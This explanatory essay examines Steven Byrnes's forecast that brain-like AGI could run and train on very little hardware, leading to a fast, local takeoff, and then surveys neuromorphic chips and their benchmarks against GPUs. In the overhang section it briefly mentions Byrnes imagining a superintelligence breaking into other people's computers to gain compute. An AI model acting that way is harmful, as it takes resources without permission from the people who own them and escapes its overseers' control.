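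So far, AI has helped emulation research more than the reverse. Researchers now use machine learning to trace neurons through brain images. The 2026 memo sorts 20 major innovations in deep learning by how much neuroscience influenced them. It finds a direct influence on only two, the neural network itself (1958) and the convolutional network used for images (1989). It finds a weak connection for five more and none for the other 13, which include backpropagation and the Transformer. None of the 20 came from an emulation or connectome project. The memo estimates that another $100 million for emulation research would make advanced AI arrive about a day sooner.

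The classification involves judgement, and even an accurate history can't rule out Bostrom's second premise. Researchers completed the first connectome of an adult fly's brain only in 2024, so AI developers have had little time to learn from it. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to find out which biological details an emulation needs by measuring structure, activity and molecules in the same worms, fish and flies. Designers of neuromorphic AI could use the results to decide which details to leave out.

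The memo allows for a single discovery of this kind. Its author considers it generous to assume a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience will supply something fundamental that AI research lacks, speeding up AI by five years. The average gain is one year per decade, but the five years would come all at once or not at all.

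## The claim that brain-like AI would need little computing power

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks that someone will eventually work out how the human brain learns and build what he calls brain-like AGI. In his essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that this AI would need so little hardware that a small group could create superintelligence on a few chips, with almost no warning. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap from unimpressive to superhuman.) He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect large language models (LLMs) to improve smoothly until they reach superintelligence.

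### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes regards the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts with random connections and runs across about 100 million similar units. With this one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors on the savannah needed. The instructions for building a brain must also fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 16,000 times as much space, so the genes can't specify the connections one by one. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet.

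Byrnes thinks LLMs can't, for example, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. LLMs get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which gives them a great deal of knowledge quickly but no clear way to go far beyond it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with their sign language. Byrnes doubts that an LLM would do the same if its training text contained no grammar.

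He also guesses that human-level AI working at human speed would need roughly one gaming graphics card, and that the same card could train it from scratch.

Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive brain-like AI to superintelligence would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. In AI 2027's scenario, which assumes that LLMs continue to improve, the same step takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and little more to get it far beyond. A brain-like AI would likewise have to build up its own understanding. In his view, it would attract little money or attention until it could do something LLMs can't, and by then its developers would have almost finished. They could then give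 it more neurons, speed it up or copy it.

If all this is right, takeoff would last two years at most, and a single training run might produce both the first impressive system and the first superintelligence within the same week. It wouldn't require AI to improve itself. Bostrom expresses the speed of takeoff as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect LLMs to bring a fast takeoff usually think recalcitrance will be high but that AI researchers will supply an enormous and growing effort. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low, so a few human researchers would be enough. He also expects takeoff to be local, with one group far ahead and the rest of the world much as it is today. A cautious group could slow down to run tests,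 but he thinks this would gain months at best. He puts the arrival of superintelligence "probably" 5 to 25 years away.

### Estimates of the brain's computation

Byrnes explains his hardware estimate in an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). It starts from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, one of whose methods is to count the signals that pass between neurons. When a neuron fires, its spike crosses synapses to other neurons, and a computer doing the same job would have to perform some arithmetic for each crossing. The computing power for one brain is then

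r = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse.

Carlsmith's estimate multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and by 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse. The low values give 10^13 FLOP/s and the high values give 10^17. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10^15, a factor of 100 from either end.

Byrnes considers the high values too cautious. The 10^15 synapse figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and generous rounding, and he thinks the average firing rate is closer to 0.1 than to 1. He also thinks one FLOP per spike is enough, partly because in one model of cortical neurons, the neurons' branches do little more than simple logic. He therefore treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound.

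Byrnes would reduce the figure further, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't have to simulate its neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He also cites the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A 25-megahertz PC could imitate it well enough to play the games, but a programmer struggled to run a perfect imitation on a 3-gigahertz machine.

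Byrnes doesn't justify the size of this reduction. It may partly count the same saving twice, because the starting figure allows one FLOP per spike, which already ignores nearly all of a neuron's chemistry. That figure is therefore closer to what a rough imitation of the brain would need than to what an exact one would.

Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, the best consumer graphics card of January 2023, could run human-level AI at human speed. The card performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the best gaming PC of 2033 could run the AI at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both estimates are for an AI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after the method for building one becomes widely known.

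AI Impacts' definition of an overhang concerns the first human-level AI, which would probably be less efficient than later ones. But Byrnes doubts that it would need one of the world's largest computers. Researchers tinker far more on small machines, and a university group or start-up that found a better algorithm might first try to reach human level with the computers it already had.

Other forecasters have given much higher figures. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI matching people on a set of tests would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first such AI appeared. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters expected developers to succeed by scaling up existing methods.

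In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, one reader objects that an RTX 4090 reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers, whereas the brain's activity is sparse, with few synapses carrying a signal at any moment. A program that updated all 10^14 synapses 100 times a second would perform at least 10^16 operations a second, although at 0.1 spikes per second per neuron the brain sends only 10^13 signals a second. The program could skip the inactive synapses, but then the card would spend much of its time looking up scattered numbers in memory. Byrnes's estimate therefore requires an algorithm that both needs few operations and suits graphics cards.

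Even a perfect count of the brain's operations wouldn't supply the algorithm for thinking like a person. Since at least January 2023, gamers have owned graphics cards with roughly the computing power Byrnes thinks necessary, but nobody knows how to program one to do it. Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano as saying that superhuman chess takes a computation much smaller than an insect's brain. Byrnes estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play at that level, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. People find chess hard and bees can't play it, so brain size is a poor guide to how much computation a task requires once someone knows how to program it.

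### Memory

An AI also has to store what it knows. Byrnes estimates that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in an LLM, such as grammar and facts about the world, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10^11 bits, or about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with a similar amount. An RTX 4090 can read 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

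In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes kept his odds for the gaming PC, but the change weakens his case. His original argument assumed 16 gigabytes of memory, which couldn't hold an AI close to the new limit. Even with enough memory, the card could read through everything only ten times a second.

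Byrnes had already suggested that this might not matter, because most memories seem to lie dormant. Someone looking at a painting may not think of a drawing from school until a friend gives them a hint. If an AI worked the same way, it might be able to keep most of its knowledge in slower, cheaper storage. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell disagrees with Byrnes and thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards, mainly because of the memory required. Byrnes lists an error of this kind among the more plausible ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more.

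### Running cost and training cost

10^14 FLOP/s would not be an unusually low amount of computing power for running an AI. According to Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5, a copy that kept pace with a person on software tasks would use between about 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Byrnes's forecast is unusual in how much the AI could do with that computing power and in how little computing power a developer would need to train it.

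Cheap running doesn't guarantee cheap training. Extrapolating from language models, Holden Karnofsky suggested that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much compute as having it work for a year. For a human engineer the ratio is about 20, since it takes twenty years to bring one up. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a child, its training compute would be

C = 20 years × r = 6.3 × 10^8 seconds × r.

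With r at 10^14 FLOP/s, C is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. *Foom & Doom 1* gives a similar figure, a thousandth of the compute used to train LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. An RTX 4090 running at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s would need more than seven years to perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP. With low-precision arithmetic, the card might approach 10^15 FLOP/s and finish in under eight months, which fits Byrnes's guess of "many months" on a single card.

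He expects developers to use about ten H100s instead and finish in a couple of weeks. To do 2 × 10^22 FLOP in two weeks, the chips would have to run at about 80 per cent of their maximum 8-bit speed. At 40 per cent, the run would take a month, which hardly affects the argument.

The uncertainty about the brain's speed does not affect this conclusion much either. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a twenty-year childhood comes to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is three times the training compute of GPT-4 but only an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Leading companies would therefore already have enough hardware to train a brain-like AI, if one childhood's worth of learning is enough.

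A common objection is that hundreds of millions of years of evolution amount to a kind of training for a newborn's brain. Byrnes accepts that the brain inherits some fine-tuning, such as how its parts connect and how fast they learn. But he thinks a small team could find adequate settings by trial and error, since the genome has so little room for complicated ones.

The size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be, but not how long it takes to find. A four-digit lock code is very short, yet a thief may have to try 10,000 codes to find it. At 2 × 10^22 FLOP each, a team could make 1,000 full training runs with the compute that went into GPT-4. Repeating evolution's search would make brain-like AI compute-intensive only if it took far more runs than that, or needed ideas that trial and error would never suggest. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* would give some weight to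 training compute near that of a single lifetime and some to compute near that of all of evolution. Evolution was extremely wasteful, but another reader points out that it had far more data than one lifetime provides.

### How many copies existing chips could run

The table applies several estimates of r to the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, with each again assumed to sustain 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

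| Estimate | FLOP/s per copy | On OpenAI's research chips | On all operating AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound, reduced by a factor of 100 | 10^12 | 260 million | 4.8 billion |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 | 2.6 million | 48 million |
| Midpoint of Carlsmith's range | 10^15 | 260,000 | 4.8 million |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 2,600 | 48,000 |
| Metaculus median, January 2023 | 3 × 10^17 | 850 | 16,000 |

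Byrnes expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. If each copy needed 10^14 FLOP/s, his upper bound, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run 400 million copies at their full rated speed, but only 60 million at a more realistic 15 per cent of it. To run hundreds of millions at that lower speed, each copy would have to need somewhat less computing power than his upper bound, as he believes it does. Even 60 million copies would be an extreme overhang, with more AI workers than many countries have people.

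However, a group that trained a brain-like AI on ten H100s would control less than a millionth of the world's operating chips. It could run about 30 copies of the AI on those ten, compared with about 10 trillion on the training cluster in Davidson's best guess. At first, the size of the overhang would therefore matter less than how quickly the group could get more machines.

Renting enough chips to run many copies of an AI might not take long. Byrnes noted in 2023 that eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost less than $10 an hour to rent. He considered that enough to run an AI as capable as John von Neumann, even if his estimate of the computing power needed was ten times too low. Copies that earned a professional's wage could pay for many more. Byrnes also imagines a superintelligence breaking into other people's computers. Chips are scarcer now, but if each copy needed 10^14 FLOP/s, 1 per cent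 of the chips in operation would run 480,000 copies.

### Why has nobody found the algorithm?

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that if a far better kind of AI were possible, one might expect someone to have found it already, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that remains unproved despite a $1 million prize. Its proof could be short and still be very hard to find.

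Suitcases are a weak comparison, because few people were trying hard to improve them. The Riemann hypothesis is closer to AI because many people have worked hard on it, but nobody knows whether it has a short proof. A better example is Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect, which Byrnes describes as a simple framework that cleared up decades of confusion.

The high cost of experiments may also have held researchers back. One commenter on the essay puts the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Small groups are only now becoming able to afford many experiments on that scale.

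Byrnes's main evidence that an undiscovered algorithm exists is the cortex, but some of his readers doubt that the cortex's algorithm is undiscovered. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another commenter, who has modelled the basal ganglia, a set of structures beneath the cortex, suggests that LLMs may instead lack an equivalent of those deeper regions. Human-level AI would then be an LLM with some additional parts, and it would probably still need an LLM's expensive training. In reply to a similar suggestion, Byrnes said that LLM developers already know about the useful mechanisms outside the cortex, such as learning from errors in predicted reward, and use them where they help.

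Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the cortex's six or so layers do. Byrnes says some come with working simulations, but that after decades of work and billions of dollars, these are still toy models with no practical use. He expects progress to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results openly. Many of these researchers say their work makes AI more robust, adaptable or controllable, and he thinks they sincerely believe it will make AI safer. In his own safety research at Astera, he has been studying how the brain's reward system produces social instincts, such as the wish to be kind to friends, in the hope of giving future AI better motives.

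The poor results so far are weaker evidence against his view than they might seem, because he predicts that brain-like AI will look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds. But they provide no evidence that a brain-like algorithm can learn a human's range of skills on a graphics card.

### Would the first version be weak?

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that an inefficient version of brain-like AI would come first. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone would probably use a large cluster to train a cruder system that could automate much of AI research. Developers might also combine the brain-like method with LLMs, which would make progress smoother.

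Byrnes can't think of anything that would hold the cruder system back. Such an obstacle would have to let the new method do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. If developers got stuck on a detail, he adds, they could consult 100,000 neuroscience papers.

The commenter suggests efficiency, since the first useful version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain to learn the same things. If it also needed 1,000 times as much to run, r, the compute needed to run one copy, would be 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^14, and all the AI chips in operation could run 48,000 copies instead of 48 million. If developers then reduced r tenfold each year, roughly the recent rate for LLMs, reaching Byrnes's figure of 10^14 would take three years.

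Byrnes expects researchers to do most of this optimization work earlier, before the AI can do much. He argues that nobody would wait a year for a training run when a few months of programming could make it much shorter. In July 2026 he added that LLMs have had a long series of efficiency gains because they depend on huge amounts of data and compute, and that brain-like AI wouldn't have this dependence. Neither argument rules out a basic inefficiency that only appears at full scale.

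Another commenter points out that evolution proceeds in small steps, each of which has to be useful. If the brain's algorithm combines, say, twenty innovations, an AI with half of them should be useful too. A third replies that people who copy a finished machine may add the parts in a different order, and that a copy of a steam engine might not run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that a half-finished brain-like AI could do something, but thinks LLMs would do it better, so few people would care.

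This reply becomes more persuasive as LLMs improve, because a new method then has to be closer to finished before anyone notices it. But better LLMs will also make the jump to superintelligence smaller when it comes.

AlphaZero is also a less clear precedent than Byrnes suggests. The first commenter estimates that it took 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled player to far beyond the best humans. Even 300 times Byrnes's training figure is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what GPT-4 took. The commenter expects slower gains in practice, with each tenfold increase in compute moving an AI up by 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, the 5.5 standard deviations it would need to climb take about 40,000 times the compute, or 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The disagreement is mostly about how much compute an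 AI needs to reach human level. If Byrnes is right about that, a large company might get well beyond human level with a single training run.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also predicts a smoother transition, in which companies keep enlarging LLMs while that works, then try other proposals until one allows progress to continue from the same point and at the same rate. The post also gives a reason to expect a jump. Getting from the Transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because companies had to build up their computing power, whereas the inventors of the next method could use existing data centres.

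The post also gives a rough estimate of when that method might appear. It assumes that if the last advance of a given size came T years ago, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

T / (T + t).

The Transformer appeared nine years before the post, so the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine. The rule doesn't use any information about what AI researchers are doing, but its dates are similar to Byrnes's.

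### The record of language models in 2026

Byrnes's forecast also requires that LLMs don't reach superintelligence first. In 2025 he wrote that they never would, whatever developers added to them. Since then AI agents have become able to do hours of programming on their own. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, he says he had never had a firm view of how far LLMs would get but would admit to some surprise if pressed.

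He has also stopped saying that LLMs will "plateau", a word he calls a poor choice in a note added to his older post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He now says that LLMs will keep getting better at many things but will never match people at others. Similarly, a chess program would be stuck at 50 per cent on a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, even while its chess kept improving.

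Byrnes thinks the main thing LLMs lack is the ability to build new ideas on top of other new ideas, month after month. An LLM holds what it works out during a task in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, whereas people gradually absorb what they learn. Byrnes imagines millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new training data. He doubts that they would develop science and technology from scratch, as humanity did.

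Byrnes's interviewer suggested that another program could take notes on an LLM's work and retrain it every few days. One reader similarly proposed having a million copies of a model each work for a week, then using their experience to help train the next model. Byrnes thinks the models would learn their own mistakes along with their discoveries and gradually get worse. Another reader replied that experiments and human reviewers could catch many of the mistakes. Developers can test whether such retraining works, and if it does, Byrnes would lose much of his reason for expecting LLMs to fall short.

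In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that LLMs still get most of their abilities from human text. Even if half of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning, he writes, it may supply only 0.01 per cent of the information they learn. Several readers objected that some information matters far more than the rest. A good method of reasoning might take up about as much space as the name of a bakery's best pastry, but only the method helps to solve new problems. Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning makes LLMs much better at the tasks companies care about, and he reworded a heading that had seemed to equate information with ability.

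LLMs have also begun to produce new results in mathematics. Byrnes says in the comments that mathematicians can understand these results quickly, using ideas they already have, whereas a student needs years to master an advanced field. In his view, LLMs have added to human mathematics without building a new body of theory. AlphaZero, by contrast, went beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours. Byrnes still believes that LLMs can't do a certain kind of "figuring things out", "not now and not ever", but admits he finds it hard to turn this into specific predictions.

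That admission makes the premise hard to assess. Nothing LLMs had done by summer 2026 clearly contradicts it, but Byrnes now allows for many achievements that would have surprised him earlier. The progress of agents and the new mathematical results make it less likely that LLMs will stop well short of human-level AI, but they are weaker evidence about whether there is a method that needs much less computing power.

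LLMs might also discover a brain-like algorithm themselves. Byrnes expects them to help researchers as other software does, without taking over the work. If he is wrong, he thinks the dangers would be much the same.

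## How neuromorphic chips work and what they have achieved

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to run on the kind of graphics card people already own. Designers of neuromorphic chips borrow from the brain to save energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 GPU can draw 700. The designers hope that a chip laid out more like a brain would need far less power, even if it ran an ordinary language model.

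### The cost of moving data

In nearly all computers since the 1940s, the processor fetches data from a separate memory, works on it and sends the results back. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* reports energy figures that Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave at a conference in 2026. He said a low-precision multiply-add (one multiplication and one addition) uses 10 femtojoules, or 10^−14 joules, and fetching the data for it from external memory uses about 1,000 times as much energy.

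When a language model with 8 billion parameters writes for one user, the chip has to fetch every parameter for each token and use it once. By Dally's figures, the arithmetic takes 0.08 millijoules per token and the fetching takes 80. If the chip serves 64 users together, it can use each parameter 64 times per fetch, which reduces the fetching to 1.25 millijoules per token, still about 16 times as much as the arithmetic.

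Neuromorphic chips keep data beside the circuits that use it. IBM's NorthPole chip has 256 small cores, each with its own arithmetic circuits and 0.75 megabytes of memory. A model's parameters stay in those cores while it runs, and only small intermediate results travel from one chip to the next. Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 cores, each of which can hold the current state of up to 8,192 artificial neurons. In eeNews Europe's *Review looks at roadmap for neuromorphic computing at scale*, Gert Cauwenberghs, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, compares the dense connections within such cores to the brain's grey matter and the sparser ones between cores to its white matter.

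The drawback is that on-chip memory takes up a lot of room. NorthPole is a large chip, about 800 square millimetres, but it holds only 224 megabytes. The example's 8 billion parameters would fill 4,000 megabytes even at 4 bits each, so the model needs many chips.

### Spiking neurons

Most neurons in the brain are not firing at any given moment. Many neuromorphic chips imitate this with event-driven operation, in which a unit does work only when a signal reaches it. The signal is usually a spike, which is either present or absent, with no magnitude.

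The standard simple model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a single number V, which rises when spikes arrive and otherwise leaks away. At each time step t,

V(t) = λ × V(t − 1) + Σ wᵢ × sᵢ(t).

Here sᵢ(t) is 1 if input i spikes at that step and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the strength of the connection, and λ is the fraction of the old V that remains after the leak. If V reaches a threshold θ, the neuron sends out a spike and V returns to zero.

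The table follows a neuron with one input, where λ is 0.8, w is 0.5 and θ is 1.

| Step | Input | V | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spike | 0.50 | None |
| 2 | None | 0.40 | None |
| 3 | Spike | 0.82 | None |
| 4 | Spike | 1.16 | Spike, and V returns to 0 |
| 5 | None | 0 | None |

The neuron fires because three spikes arrive close together. If spikes came only once every four steps, V would never rise above 0.85 and the neuron would never fire, however long they continued. The timing of spikes can therefore carry information. The arithmetic also takes little computation, because s is always 0 or 1, so the chip can add w without multiplying.

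In many designs, a neuron also does not respond to new inputs for a brief period after each spike. Live Science's *China’s Darwin Monkey is the world’s largest brain-inspired supercomputer* notes that this limits how often neurons fire, which helps reduce power consumption.

Loihi 2 is more flexible than the simple model. Programmers can write their own rules for its neurons, and a message between neurons can carry a number of up to 32 bits. A neuron whose output is zero sends no message, so the chip can also save work on conventional neural networks in which many outputs are zero. NorthPole multiplies grids of numbers much as a graphics processor does, without using spikes. Its main brain-inspired feature is the arrangement of its memory.

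### When silence saves energy

If each of the 1,000 units in one layer connects to all 1,000 units in the next, a chip that processes every connection performs a million operations. If only 5 per cent of the units in the first layer are active, an event-driven chip delivers 50 signals to 1,000 units each, which takes 50,000 operations, a twentieth as many.

The energy saving is smaller, because the chip has to route each signal and look up the connections it affects. Relative to processing the whole grid once, the energy is roughly

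E = a × k × T,

where a is the share of units that are active, k is how much more energy an event-driven operation takes than an ordinary one, and T is the number of time steps the network needs for an answer. If k is 5 and T is 1, the event-driven chip uses a quarter of the energy when 5 per cent of units are active. When all of them are active, it uses five times as much. The two chips break even at 20 per cent.

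The number of steps also matters. Some spiking networks represent a number by how often a neuron fires, which takes several steps. If the network in the example needed four steps, even 5 per cent activity would save nothing. The values of k and T are illustrative, but this trade-off applies to any event-driven chip.

Neuromorphic chips suit sensors because most of what a sensor records doesn't change from one moment to the next. The image from a camera in an empty corridor, for example, barely changes until someone walks in. Antipov (2026), in *Компьютер, который умеет молчать. Зачем нужны нейроморфные чипы*, expects drones, cameras and sensors to be the main testing ground for neuromorphic chips. 魏 (2026), in *WRC2026*, describes brain-inspired computing in robotics as starting with sensing and low-level control.

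Language models are a poor match for neuromorphic chips because most of their arithmetic is dense. Each layer multiplies a long list of numbers, few of them zero, by a large grid of parameters. When a model reads a prompt of 16,000 tokens, a graphics processor can ideally fetch each parameter once and use it 16,000 times, so fetching takes much less time than the arithmetic. The numbers also arrive in a regular order, so the processor doesn't have to look up where each one goes. Graphics processors have the same advantages in training. Memory beside the processor is much more useful when a model writes one token at a time for a single user.

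Zeros don't always save memory, either. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model adapted for Intel's chip. About 35 per cent of the model's connection strengths are zero, and the chip can skip the calculations that involve them. But storing only the non-zero values and their positions would take about 7.5 times as much memory as storing the full grid.

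### Analogue devices

Digital chips represent a number as a pattern of ones and zeros, while analogue chips represent it as a voltage or a current. One analogue component is the memristor, a resistor that changes its resistance when a suitable current passes through it and keeps the new value. It can therefore store the strength of a connection.

Engineers can arrange memristors in a grid, with one at each crossing of a row and a column. If they apply a voltage Vᵢ to each row, the current that flows out of column j is

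Iⱼ = Σ Gᵢⱼ × Vᵢ,

where Gᵢⱼ is the conductance of a memristor, the inverse of its resistance. Each memristor performs a multiplication and the wires do the adding. The grid multiplies a list of numbers by a whole table in one step, in the place where the table is stored. This would save energy even if every unit were active, so analogue grids could in principle suit language models better than spikes do.

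In practice, memristors differ slightly from one another, their resistances drift, and noise builds up from layer to layer. Converting signals between analogue and digital form also takes energy. Digital designs avoid these problems and give the same answer every time. Loihi 2, NorthPole and Zhejiang University's Darwin chips are all digital. So is SpiNNaker2, developed by researchers in Manchester and Dresden, which simulates neurons in software on many small, general-purpose processors. BrainScaleS, at Heidelberg University, combines analogue and digital circuits.

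### The largest machines

Intel released Loihi 2 in 2021. According to Physics Today's *A computing hardware approach aspires to emulate the brain*, each chip can simulate about a million neurons. The first Loihi could simulate 131,000. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, uses Hala Point, a machine that contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and is about the size of a microwave oven.

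| Machine | Announced | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hala Point** (Intel) | April 2024 | 1,152 Loihi 2 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | At most 2,600 W |
| **Darwin Monkey** (Zhejiang University) | August 2025 | 960 Darwin 3 | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 W in typical use |
| **NorthPole rack** (IBM) | November 2025 | 288 NorthPole | None | None | About 30,000 W |

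The figures for Hala Point come from Intel, and those for Darwin Monkey come from insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong, is now the largest neuromorphic computer by number of neurons. Zhejiang University says that it has nearly as many neurons as a macaque's brain and that its chips can keep learning while they run. Intel compares Hala Point to an owl's brain.

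A machine with as many neurons as an owl can't necessarily do what an owl does. The artificial neurons are also much less connected than those in a human brain. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, whereas the human brain has more than 1,000 (100 trillion synapses for about 80 billion neurons).

Neither machine comes near the brain's efficiency. Providing 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which would draw 2 megawatts at full power. A thousand Darwin Monkeys would draw about the same. That is 100,000 times as much power as a brain uses. However, electronic neurons can run faster than biological ones, which would make up for some of the difference.

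Intel makes a more favourable comparison with ordinary chips. Data Center Dynamics' *Intel unveils 1.15bn neuron neuromorphic system Hala Point* reports Intel's claim that Hala Point can perform up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each watt. An H100 at its rated speed and power performs about 2.9 trillion. Both are manufacturers' best-case figures, and neither machine will reach them on every kind of program.

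### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu and colleagues ran a more informative test. They started with a 370-million-parameter language model from an earlier project. Its designers had limited its connection strengths to three values (a positive number, its negative and zero), so the chip can mostly add and subtract instead of multiplying. The model also keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of looking back over the whole text as a Transformer does, so the energy used per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

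The researchers spread the model's 24 blocks over 24 Loihi 2 chips. For comparison, they ran two slightly larger Transformers on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a 15-watt board for robots and other small devices. They also ran the 370-million-parameter model on an H100. Each chip served one user at a time. The table gives the results for texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Chip and model | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: millijoules per token | Reading: tokens per second | Reading: millijoules per token |
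|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loihi 2**, 370 million parameters | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| **Jetson**, Llama-style, 400 million | 12.8 | 1,200 | 1,440 | 11.5 |
| **Jetson**, Qwen, 500 million | 12.6 | 1,200 | 3,617 | 5.3 |
| **H100**, same model as Loihi 2 | 13.5 | 9,800 | 84,600 | 0.9 |

Loihi 2 wrote about three times as fast as the Jetson, using about a third of the energy. On shorter texts, it used a little over half as much energy as the Jetson. But these results reflect differences between the models as well as the chips. The team couldn't run the same model on the Jetson because the board didn't support the necessary software. The Jetson's models also used 16-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 stored its parameters in 8 bits. The Qwen model was also more capable, averaging 51 per cent on six standard tests, compared with 40 per cent for the original version of Loihi 2's model.

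The H100 used 24 times as much energy as Loihi 2 to write text but only a quarter as much to read it. Slow software partly explains its poor result for writing. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) reports 406 tokens per second from an H100 serving a single user with a model eight times as large. Even at its full 700 watts, that H100 would have used only 1.7 joules per token. Loihi 2 would need about 3.3 joules per token for a model that size if its energy use grew in proportion to model size.

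Abreu and colleagues call their Loihi 2 figures estimates in the main text. In an appendix, they explain that they measured the power of the 24-chip system directly, but left out the layers that convert words into numbers and back. The layer that converts numbers back into words would need about seven more chips. From a test of one block on one chip, they had predicted that the full system would process 71 tokens per second at 59 millijoules each, but the real system used almost seven times as much energy per token. They expect further work to close much of this gap.

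### NorthPole against graphics processors

Appuswamy and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 NorthPole cards and on four types of Nvidia processor. They report that NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as the H100, but the H100 was serving only one user in that comparison.

| Chip | Users served together | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
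| **H100** | 1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **H100** | 16 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| **L4**, a low-power Nvidia card | 64 | 46.3 | 19.2 |
| **NorthPole**, 16 cards | 28 | 1.0 | 42.2 |

With 16 users, the H100's disadvantage shrinks to a factor of nine. Against the L4 with 64 users, NorthPole is only 2.2 times as efficient, but it produces each user's tokens 47 times as fast. Graphics processors have a trade-off between speed and efficiency, and NorthPole is better on both.

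The researchers measured the speed of all the chips but the power use of only NorthPole. They assumed that each Nvidia chip's power use stayed constant however many users it served, which they acknowledge may understate its efficiency. NorthPole also calculated with 4-bit numbers, while the Nvidia chips used 16-bit numbers because the researchers knew of no suitable 4-bit software for them. The researchers attribute most of NorthPole's advantage to its fast on-chip memory. Nvidia has since released more efficient processors, some with 4-bit arithmetic, but IBM made NorthPole with an older manufacturing process than any other chip in the test and could improve it too.

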